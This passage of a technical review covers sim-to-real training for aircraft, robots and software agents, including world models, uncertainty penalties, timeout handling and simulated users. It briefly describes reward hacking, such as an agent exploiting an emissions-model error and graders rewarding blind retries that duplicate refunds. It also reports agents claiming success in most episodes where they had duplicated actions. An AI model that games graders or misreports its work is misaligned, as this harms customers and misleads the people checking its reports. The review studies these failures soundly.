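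No fuel burned in either study, and the simulator calculated the emissions, so an agent could still earn reward through an error in the emissions model even though the valves were real. Testing on real hardware can also reveal effects that training left out. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a controller transferred better than the alternatives but still fell short on hardware, possibly because of extra actuator friction and nonlinear spring behavior.

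### An aircraft that imitates other aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades. A 2022 upgrade allowed AI agents to fly it, and it became the main testbed for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019 to develop agents for dogfights.

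ACE agents first fought in simulation, where one beat an experienced F-16 pilot in August 2020. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes the later steps in *Autonomy for the World*. It trained its agents in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents, then tested them in a detailed simulator, on aircraft hardware connected to a simulation, and finally in supervised flight. To qualify, an agent had to win more than 90% of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones.

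According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, agents from ACE and a related programme flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first, but skipped that stage and saved at least a year.

The ACE agents operated the stick, rudder and throttle, while the F-16's flight control system moved the control surfaces and kept the aircraft stable. An F-16 is unstable without this system, as the test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. Like Spot's walking controller, the flight control system was a real lower layer of control that handled some of the hardest physics.

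### Differences between simulation and flight

In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager reports no major problems in the first flights but "some differences" from simulation, which he does not specify. Shield AI gives an example in which pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, so engineers added a training rule that limited closing speed according to distance. Precision and safety improved in the next tests. The fault may have been in the agent's objective as much as in the simulated physics.

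Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, provide a more exact example from flights in September 2024, with a human pilot instead of an agent. Their software was meant to keep the acceleration the pilot felt between 0.2 and 4 g. It used a simple model of the aircraft's response:

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

N is the actual acceleration in g, u is the commanded acceleration, and τ is the response time. In this model N moves towards u but never passes it, so limiting u to 4 guarantees that N stays within 4. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured acceleration exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, because the real actuators are more complicated than the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest a safety margin or a better actuator model. An agent trained with the simple model could have learned to fly exactly at the limit and would then have exceeded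 it repeatedly.

### Changing the software between flights

According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the ACE team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights took place between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). AFRL reports that engineers could switch between agents in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours. Such frequent changes help developers fix problems quickly, but they also mean that the 21 flights did not all test the same policy.

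The aircraft's protections made this pace possible because they did not depend on the agent. The Air Current reports that an automatic system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Shield AI also lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

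The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters with a crewed F-16, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That result is encouraging, but it does not cover the earlier flights or show how the agents would behave without the automatic limits. DARPA declined to say who won the first dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

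### Real sensors and uncertain models

The X-62A was a real aircraft, but some of its agents' observations were artificial. DARPA's programme manager told Aerospace America that the agents had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. Search explains that they received data about the opponent from the opponent itself. A policy trained and tested this way has never had to deal with a radar that loses its target.

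DARPA's next programme, AI Reinforcements (AIR), fits ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets agents fly them without changes to the aircraft's core software. DARPA (2026) announced the first of these flights in July. A pilot can switch between human and AI control, and the agents will have to use the same sensors as the rest of the fleet.

AIR also aims to improve the simulators with fast, accurate models that "capture uncertainty and automatically improve with more data," according to DARPA's *AIR* page. For example, a model might predict a turn rate of 15 ± 0.5 degrees a second for a familiar manoeuvre, but 15 ± 4 for one that the aircraft has rarely flown. Training could then vary the turn rate more widely for the rarely flown manoeuvre, and engineers would know where another test flight would be most informative. Both uses depend on the model's uncertainty estimates being reliable. DARPA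 presents such models as a goal and gives no results.

Hobbs and colleagues tried a related idea on their satellite's flight data. They used a statistical model fitted to simulations to estimate whether the policy would meet its pointing requirements and whether conditions resembled those in the simulations. The model's forecast began to fall about 350 seconds before the satellite stopped pointing close enough to its target. The satellite was correctly turning away from the Sun at the time, so the model had predicted a necessary compromise rather than a malfunction.

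### Using scarce hardware time

Hardware can't run faster than real time. The software version of Picerno and colleagues' engine ran 7.5 times faster than real time, so a thousand copies could simulate 295 hours of driving in under two and a half minutes. Hardware also costs more. Search estimates that ACE took tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts for flights on a single aircraft. Laboratories can spread the cost by sharing equipment. Georgia Tech's Robotarium, for example, lets outside researchers run experiments remotely on small wheeled robots.

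An agent trained on only one copy of a component can adapt to that copy's quirks, much as it can adapt to the quirks of a physics engine. Testing the policy on a second valve or motor would help reveal this. Parts also wear during training, and a rig with new parts doesn't represent a machine that has been in service for years. Picerno and colleagues' engine models don't include ageing either.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend developing the policy in simple simulations, using the real processor to check timing and connections, and saving other hardware for risky scenarios or final designs. Their eight hardware tests were enough to check for obvious faults, but even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of about 30%. When a hardware test reveals a delay or limit missing from the simulator, engineers can measure it and add it, as Batista and colleagues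 did with their vessel's thrusters. The agent can then practise with it for millions of steps.

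## Simulators learned from recorded data

A neural network can learn from recordings of real hardware to predict what the machine will do next, and a policy can then train on those predictions. Researchers call such a network a *world model*. Unlike a residual model, which corrects a physics engine, a world model replaces the engine, so nobody has to write equations for gear friction or the folds of a shirt. However, its predictions are only dependable in situations that resemble the recordings.

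### Training on predictions

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Record the real system's states or camera images, along with the commands it received.
2. Train a network to predict the next state or image from the last few and a command.
3. Start from a recorded moment and let the policy choose an action. Feed the network's prediction back in as if it were real, and repeat. The resulting sequence is a *rollout*.
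4. Score the rollout with a reward formula, or with a second network that judges images, and update the policy.

The ANYmal robot model that Singh audited takes as input the last 32 states, each with 45 measurements such as joint angles and speeds. Between policy updates, 4,096 simulated robots each run for 100 time steps, or two seconds of walking.

Because each prediction becomes part of the next input, errors can build up. Suppose every prediction adds 1 millimetre of error and multiplies the existing error by a:

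next error = a × error + 1 mm

If a is 1.05, the error after 100 steps is 2.6 metres. If a is 0.95, it never exceeds 20 millimetres. A test of a single prediction would show an error of 1 millimetre in both cases.

Whether small errors grow or shrink depends partly on how developers train the network. In the simplest method, the network always starts from a true recorded state and predicts one step, so it isn't trained to recover from its own errors. Developers can instead train it on several steps of its own predictions. Singh's measurements imply that a small error grew about 3.4-fold over two seconds with one-step training, but shrank to about 40% of its original size with eight-step training. Even when small errors shrink, the network can still settle into the wrong motion.

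### Three kinds of learned simulator

| Kind | What it learns from recordings | What computes the motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compact dynamics model | How joint angles, speeds and similar quantities change | A neural network |
| Video model | What the cameras will show after each action | A neural network |
| Reconstructed scene | The shape, position and appearance of real objects | Mostly a conventional physics engine |

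Compact models run fast enough to simulate thousands of robots at once, but ANYmal's model has no camera or terrain input, so it can't represent a staircase.

Video models can include anything a camera sees, and developers can start from a network already trained on large collections of video. But the images these models generate can look right while the motion is wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) benchmarked such models in *WorldArena 2.0* and found that commercial video generators produced the best-looking images, but models built for robotics scored more than three times as high on movement accuracy.

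Engineers reconstruct a scene by scanning a real workplace and turning the scan into a three-dimensional model. A physics engine calculates what happens when the robot touches something. This avoids most invented motion, but a scan can't show how heavy a box is, so engineers still have to estimate masses and friction.

### Keeping the policy away from bad predictions

One safeguard is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) starts them from states that a policy has reached in the real environment and runs the model for only a few steps from each. Short rollouts can still cover a whole task if they start from every stage of it. But a short rollout may stop before an action's consequences appear, so the developers need some estimate of what would have followed.

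Another safeguard is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this disagreement measures gaps in what the networks have learned, not randomness in the events they predict. After enough recorded coin tosses, for example, every network would predict a 50% chance of heads, so the networks would agree even though each toss is unpredictable.

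The learning algorithm can then subtract a penalty for entering poorly known regions:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is the uncertainty about what follows action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (This λ is a fixed weight, unlike the self-adjusting multiplier for safety costs.)

Imagine that the delivery robot can leave the pavement by a ramp, which it has used often, or by driving straight off the kerb, which it has hardly ever done. Five networks predict how far it will tilt, and u is the standard deviation of their answers:

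| Route | Predicted reward | Predicted tilt in degrees | u | Penalized reward, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | 7 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Kerb | 10 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 | 5.7 | 4.3 |

Without the penalty, the robot drives off the kerb. Once λ passes about 0.6, it takes the ramp instead. But if λ is above 11, even the ramp has a negative reward, so the robot will stand still if that earns zero.

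Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) justified the penalty in *MOPO*. If u is never smaller than the total variation distance between the model and the real system, and λ is γR_max/(1 − γ), then a policy's penalized return in the model can't exceed its unpenalized return in the real system. Training therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on the policy's real return. The argument resembles the simulation lemma, but it adds up errors along the policy's path through the model, which requires no real trials.

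The guarantee requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99 R_max, so an uncertainty of 1% cancels 99% of the largest possible reward for that step. Developers also don't know the true error, so in practice they substitute an estimate, such as the networks' disagreement or predicted variance, and tune λ by experiment, which gives up the guarantee. A competing method, MOReL, ends the episode when uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets a policy pass briefly through unfamiliar states and return.

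Disagreement is a better guide to where the errors are than to how large they are. After 100 steps in Singh's audit, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. To correct this, Singh would have had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A larger λ can correct a constant error of scale but not one that grows during the rollout. The five predictors also shared most of their network, so they could easily be wrong together.

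A penalty can also be too strong. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end its episodes after a single step. Flaws in how Singh trained that simulator probably contributed. The method can work on hardware, however. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model* (2025) added the ensemble and the penalty to an earlier model of ANYmal and used them to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

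An error that all the networks share does not show up as disagreement between them. Collecting new data by running the new policy on the real machine can reveal it, because the data show what happens in the states the policy now visits. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2023) made this part of training in *DayDreamer*, where physical robots kept collecting experience while the world model and the policy learned from it.

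### Adapting a walking robot to a heavy load

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) combines several of these safeguards. The researchers used TRON 1, a two-legged robot that weighs about 19 kilograms and has points for feet. They wanted it to carry 15 kilograms and, separately, to walk on oiled ground. Its original training had varied the payload only up to 3 kilograms and friction only down to 0.4, so both conditions were outside the training range.

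They proceeded in four phases:

1. They trained a policy and a dynamics model together in a conventional simulator.
2. They recorded about 30 minutes on the real robot in each condition, using 20 different policies saved during the first phase.
3. They fine-tuned the part of the dynamics model that predicts sensor readings on these recordings. They left unchanged the part that predicts falls and quantities the robot can't measure, such as foot forces.
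4. They fine-tuned the policy inside the model, in rollouts of 100 steps (two seconds), with a penalty for disagreement and no further real trials.

Collecting data from 20 policies was important. In a simulated test with a fixed amount of data, the fine-tuned policy earned a normalized return of 0.15 when all the data came from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies and 0.90 with 320. A model trained on data from a single good policy predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed at once. Singh's fall-free recording led to a similar error. Keeping the fall predictor from the conventional simulator probably helped too, because a simulated robot can fall as often as necessary.

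Dai and colleagues first compared methods in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used in the first phase. These are the shares of ten-second segments that the robot completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Method | 15 kg payload | Low friction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original narrow randomization | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomization covering both conditions | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomization with a policy that infers the conditions | 70% | 95% |
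| Conventional simulator fitted to the recordings | 96% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics model | 97% | 99% |

The policies with wide randomization scored zero because they stayed up by walking on their knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure. The fitted simulator's policy scored zero on the slippery floor because the fitting procedure estimated friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. A better friction test might have closed much of the gap with the learned model. With the payload, the fitted simulator's policy was nearly as successful as the learned model's but used about a third more power.

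The next experiment varied the safeguards, with 500 simulated trials per setting:

| Setting | 15 kg payload | Low friction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: 100 steps, moderate penalty | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| No penalty | 94.4% | 77.6% |
| Penalty ten times as large | 83.4% | 60.4% |
| Rollouts of 10 steps | 91.2% | 86.6% |
| Rollouts of 1,000 steps | 71.4% | 12.6% |

Both safeguards therefore need tuning, and the best values for one robot may not suit another.

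The original policy failed every trial on the real robot. The adapted policies succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil, though five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. Dai and colleagues report no real-robot trials of the fitted simulator or the wider randomization, so the hardware results show that adaptation helped but not that a learned model was the best way to adapt.

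Singh had much less success with fine-tuning. After only 20 fine-tuning steps on new physics data at the original learning rate, the ANYmal model no longer produced policies that walked. One likely reason for the difference is that Singh's policies had to learn to walk inside the altered model, while those of Dai and colleagues could already walk and made limited changes.

### Practising with generated video

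In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a two-armed robot that had to sort bricks on a moving conveyor, pack a backpack and close a box. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained policy on demonstrations, recorded attempts and human corrections.

The world model has two parts. A video network predicts what the cameras will see after a short sequence of actions, and a value network estimates how close each image is to completing the task. An action sequence is scored by

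A = average value of the predicted images − value of the present image

If the robot is 40% of the way to success and the predicted images average 46%, the score is the difference, 0.06, so the video never has to continue to the end of the task. Yang and colleagues run at most two predictions in a row from each recorded image, because generated video accumulates errors. Their video network generates 25 steps in under two seconds, while the larger Cosmos model takes more than ten minutes.

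| Training | Brick sorting | Backpack | Box closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of demonstrations | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning from recordings only | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| With the world model | 85% | 85% | 95% |

These are success rates on the real robot. The round numbers would fit 20 trials per rate. If that is right, the last two rows total 53 and 30 successes out of 60 trials each, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both methods used the same recordings, which suggests that practice in the world model caused the difference.

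The recordings remained essential during that practice. In brick sorting, the success rate was 5% when recordings made up 10% of the training mix and 50% when they made up 60%. Training the two networks also took a lot of computing, roughly 3,500 processor-hours. Yang and colleagues warn that the model can still predict physically impossible events in situations that are rare in its data.

Other results from 2026 are more modest. *GroundedDream* (2026) trained a world model on 80 real trajectories and raised average success on four real tasks by 20 percentage points over imitation. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which predicts touch as well as vision, raised one policy's average success rate from 59.1% to 70.8%. It also improved a weaker policy on two tasks, but that policy's success rate stayed at zero on the other two, perhaps because reinforcement learning had no successes to learn from. *HaWMPO*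 (2026) gives the world model's predictions a hallucination score and uses it to limit how much false predictions influence the policy.

Jin and colleagues trained policies in a conventional simulator and in seven video models that imitated it, then tested all the policies in the simulator. On a bell-pressing task, success rose from 43.8% after imitation learning to 75.0% with the best video model and 87.3% with the simulator. On a bottle task, the figures were 55.1%, 70.7% and 78.9%. The best video models therefore achieved about two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain from training in the simulator. This comparison favours the conventional simulator because it matched the test environment perfectly, which no simulator does for a real robot.

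### Waymo's generated roads

In February, Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, announced the Waymo World Model, a video-based simulator. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. The description below is the company's own.

The model generates camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars make with lasers. Engineers can change the car's route, move other road users, or describe new weather in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have detected. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, the model can produce events that Waymo's fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

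Waymo argues that this is an advantage over scenes reconstructed purely from recordings, whose images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The company acknowledges that long simulations are harder to keep stable and has built a more efficient version for them.

The announcement includes no measurements of accuracy and no evidence that training in the model improves driving on real roads. Accuracy is also hardest to check for the events that make the model attractive, such as tornadoes. Waymo can compare generated lidar of a city street with real lidar, but it presumably has no recordings of a tornado to compare with the generated ones.

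### The dispute over simulation

Robotics researchers disagree about which of these approaches will matter most. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder (2026) expects developers to reconstruct real tasks in traditional simulators, train robots there and then return to the real world. He argues by analogy with language models, which first learned by imitation and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning in artificial environments. He thinks robots need the same second stage because people can't keep correcting them by hand on every new task. The analogy supports large-scale practice, but it doesn't by itself show that traditional simulators are the best place for it.

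World Labs reports early results from this approach in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (July 2026). By its own account, its robots learned complex manipulation with no real-world training data and then worked for hours on real hardware. "No real-world training data" applies only to the policy's training, because the reconstruction starts from scans and demonstrations of the real task. The system also doesn't rely purely on conventional physics. World Labs combines environments from generative models with robotic simulation, and says that cables and packaging deform in ways simple models can't fully capture.

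That difficulty is the main argument for learned simulators. The essay *learned sims* predicts that hand-built simulators will reach a limit, as hand-designed computer vision did before deep learning, because nobody can program the variety of the real world. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise describes an advantage of video models in handling objects that bend or fold. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies trained on generated data did about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real data, including on tasks with deformable objects. However, those policies were trained by imitation, which does not reward a policy for finding the model's errors.

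Others prefer to train on real robots. Engineers can hand a robot a new toy in seconds but may need hours to build an accurate simulation of it, and they still have to run the real robot to find out whether the simulation helped. However, real-world practice has no built-in score. USC's *from generalists to specialists*, a blog post that argues for real-world reinforcement learning, notes that a simulator can calculate rewards from information a real robot lacks, so the robot needs a reward function that works from images.

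A fair test would give every approach the same robot, starting policy and budget, counting engineers' time, robot time and computing. It would include rigid boxes, cloth, and a condition missing from the recordings, such as a much heavier load, and would repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of real data. If Vedder is right, reconstructed scenes with conventional physics should perform best overall, and most clearly with the heavier load, because equations for mass still apply outside the recordings. If supporters of learned simulators are right, those simulators should perform best on cloth and improve relative to the other approaches as real data increases. If direct training is best, neither kind of simulator should produce better results than using the whole budget for practice on the real robot.

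Existing studies cover only parts of this test. Dai and colleagues fitted a simulator and trained a model on the same recordings, but compared them only in simulation. Studies have also run too few real trials. Reliably distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one takes about 300 trials per method, while Jin and colleagues ran 10 to 20 per condition on their real robot.

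## Training environments for agents that work in software

An agent that works in software is typically a large language model connected to *tools*, which are commands for actions like reading a file, searching a database or sending an email. A robot's simulator has to imitate friction, cloth and weather, but a software agent can often train on copies of the programs it will use after deployment, which usually behave just like the originals. The inaccuracies in its training come mostly from things developers can't copy, such as other companies' services, the people the agent deals with, and a reliable judgement of whether it has done its job.

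### What the environment contains

Each attempt usually runs on an isolated virtual computer, so mistakes do no damage outside it and every attempt starts from the same state. The agent receives a written task and a set of tools. Sometimes a second language model plays the customer or colleague who needs help. When the agent finishes, a *grader* (a program, a model or a person) scores the work, and the score is the reward.

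Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for a newsletter that the research organization Epoch AI published in early 2026. These are some of their examples:

| Environment | Task | What the grader does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code repository | Fix a bug | Runs the repository's tests |
| Copy of Airbnb's website | Find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates | Checks the answer |
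| Copy of Excel | Make a pivot table of revenue by region | Compares the table with a reference solution |

A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a copy of a complex product like Slack can cost around $300,000. One researcher complained that many copies are hastily generated with AI and too buggy to be useful. Individual tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. One company estimates that labs then spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a bad task can waste more money in training than it cost to make.

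Tasks also need the right difficulty. Common learning algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones, so they learn nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3% at the start of training. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 73% of the time.

### The four kinds of error in software

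For a customer service agent, the four kinds of error that Liu and colleagues carry over from robotics might look like this:

| Error | In training | In deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Customers write in correct English | Customers make typing errors or write in Chinese |
| Action | Every tool has a distinct name and purpose | Two tools share a name or do nearly the same thing |
| Transition | Every tool call succeeds at once | Some calls time out or return only part of the data |
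| Reward | Only the right outcome counts | Slow or expensive tool calls matter too |

Their main example of an observation error comes from *Lost in Execution* (2026), in which Luo and colleagues gave models requests in several languages. These are the error rates for three of the five models:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
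| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |

The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the customer's language. If a field accepts only "Beijing", a call with the city's Chinese name will fail. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although they were presumably trained on far less Igbo text, so poor understanding of the language is unlikely to be the main cause. Newer models may do better, but an agent that trains only on English requests gets no practice at converting values from other languages into the form a tool accepts.

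Other changes to the text do much less harm. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small, with 22 disturbances based on documented failures of real agents. Typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%, while failed tool calls reduced it by roughly 30% and misleading information about the tools by roughly 40%.

They count the misleading information as a reward error because it concerns the tools' cost and speed. But the agent reads this information as text, and the grader stays the same, so it fits better as an observation error. With that change, observation errors would include both the least and the most harmful disturbances in the test. Developers should therefore test specific faults instead of relying on the ranking of the four categories.

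### A refund that goes through twice

Suppose an agent has to issue 30 refunds, with one tool call for each. The refund service carries out every request it receives, but on 2% of calls its reply gets lost afterwards, and the agent sees only a timeout message. The chance of at least one such timeout in the task is

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

If the agent trained on a simulated service that never failed, it could not learn how to handle a timeout. If it simply retries, the customer receives a second refund. Nearly half of its 30-refund tasks will then contain at least one duplicate, even if it scored perfectly in training.

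Adding timeouts to the simulator won't help if a simulated timeout always means that nothing happened, because retrying is then always correct. In reality, the same message can follow three different events:

| Agent's response to a timeout | Refund never happened | Refund went through | Refund still in progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry at once | Correct | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Give up | Customer unpaid | Correct | Correct |
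| Look it up, and retry if it isn't there | Correct | Correct | Duplicate |
| Retry with the same key | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The key in the last row is an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that these keys are well established in distributed computing but that designers of language model agents have not systematically adopted them.

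An engineer could build the fault and its cost into training as follows:

1. Keep a ledger of every refund the simulated service makes. Let the agent consult it only through the lookup tool that the real service provides, with the same delay.
2. Make some calls time out. Choose at random which of the three events has happened, but send the same message each time.
3. Accept keys only if the real service does. Otherwise the agent will learn to rely on a protection that it won't have.
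4. Grade the agent from the ledger, with a point for each customer who has been paid and a cost for each duplicate.

Penalizing duplicate refunds matters as much as simulating the timeouts that lead to them. If the grader checks only that every customer has been paid, an agent that retries blindly earns all 30 points. It may outscore an agent that looks refunds up first, because graders often deduct a little for extra calls. Blind retrying produces an average of 30 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.61 duplicates per task, counting retries that also time out. If the grader deducts 10 points per duplicate, the blind agent's average score drops to 23.9, while an agent that looks up completed refunds loses almost nothing.

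The simulator also needs timeouts where the refund actually failed. Otherwise, an agent could earn full marks by never retrying, and would leave customers without their refunds after deployment. *RetryBench* (2026) similarly argues that counting only duplicates when scoring favours an agent that never resolves the problem, and that counting only successful outcomes can reward a reckless retry that happened to work.

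### What current agents do after a timeout

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and software deployment. Li instructed the agents to carry out every action exactly once. When an action went through but the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

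But when the original request was still in progress, the six strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and both went through.

Li proves that no agent can avoid duplicate actions by checking alone, unless it knows how long a request can take. If a request fails, the agent must eventually resend it to finish the task. Until then, a very slow request looks exactly the same as a failed one, so the agent will also resend the slow one, and the service will carry out both copies.

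Waiting before checking works if the delay has a known limit. A two-minute wait led to the correct result in 99% of episodes when requests took 90 seconds, but an hour's wait did so in only 84% when requests could take up to two hours.

The strongest models produced fewer duplicates for actions they could not look up (13%) than for similar actions they could (around 30%). Without a lookup tool, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened, but when they had the tool they trusted its answer, which was sometimes out of date. A training environment whose lookup tool is always up to date would encourage this mistake.

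Allowing a key on every request cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4% without any training, so changing the real service is probably a better fix for this fault than training the agent to cope with it. Agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they duplicated an action, so a grader that relied on their reports would miss most duplicates.

### Training with injected faults

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on retail tasks with faulty tools. In some episodes retrying could work, in others the agent had to switch to another tool, and in the rest the task was impossible. They also tried giving the model written notes that listed alternative tools, rules for recovery, and how often each error had proved recoverable. They tested each version on 402 new tasks, in which up to 40% of tool calls failed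 or returned bad data.

| Version | Success without faults | Success with faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained with faults | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Original model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained with faults, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training helped without reducing performance on working tools, but the notes helped more. The researchers updated the notes with the true result of each test task, information that a deployed agent might lack. The trained habits transferred only weakly. Without notes, the gain was 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate set of tool-use tasks.

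In this environment, a call that times out never takes effect, so agents can't learn about duplicate refunds from it. It also gives no reward for stopping when a task is impossible. Chen and colleagues left out such a reward because it might encourage the agent to give up early.

*AgentRobustBench* also includes an experiment in domain randomization, which trained the agent with typing errors, confusing tools and misleading descriptions. The agent recovered about 27% of the accuracy lost to failed tool calls, even though it had never trained on failed calls. The researchers suggest that it had become more persistent at retrying. The benchmark gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool, including after a timeout. Retrying is harmless when the tool only looks something up, but with a refund service that lacks keys, it can issue the same refund twice.

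An earlier method, *PALADIN* (2025), inserted failures into recorded examples of tool use and had a stronger model write the recovery steps. Recordings like these can teach an agent to check before retrying if the stronger model does so in the steps it writes.

### Simulated users

Developers usually simulate customers with a language model, and these simulated customers tend to be easier to serve than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the customers played by general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

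Simulated customers often give their full name, email address and order number straight away, whereas a person might mention only a return and a first name. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was about three times as likely to be polite. An agent trained with such customers gets little practice at asking for missing details or dealing with annoyed people.

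A harder simulation isn't necessarily more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models that researchers built specifically to imitate people than with real people, apparently because those models couldn't follow their role instructions. In a small test, a prompt based on the study's findings brought some aspects of a simulated customer closer to real behaviour but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

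The results also depend on who the real users are. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users were least representative of speakers of African American and Indian English. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

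These studies tested existing agents, while *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how the simulated user affects training. The researchers trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real conversations. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants.

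The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher scores from its simulated user, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points). Using a larger version of the realistic simulator produced better assistants on a benchmark of real requests, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

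The user is part of the environment's transition function, because the user's reply determines what the assistant sees next. Suh and colleagues argue that a model role-playing the user is too predictable, so the assistant learns to handle only a narrow set of conversations. They found that assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when paired with a realistic simulator, while the assistant trained with the realistic simulator did well with both. Testing an agent with a different simulator from the one it trained with may therefore reveal some of the problem before real users encounter it.

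*MIMESIS* (2026) reports such a test on a larger scale. Agents trained with its purpose-built user simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, across all nine simulated users that neither group had seen. The test included no human users, so the advantage in real use remains unknown. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an earlier project, UserRL, in which improvements from training with simulated users held up in tests with people.

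### Copies of production systems

Developers can closely copy an agent's surroundings when they consist mostly of software. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained a programming agent with the same tools and supporting software as its product. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, and a second copy of the company's servers handled functions such as code search. A filter controlled access to the internet. Cursor deliberately departed from the product in a few places, for example by checking tool calls more strictly to encourage precision.

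The company also built a test from its engineers' own requests, because scores on public tests often correlated only loosely with usefulness. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests. The task descriptions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with at least 1,185 in the public tests, so the agent has to work out more of what the user wants.

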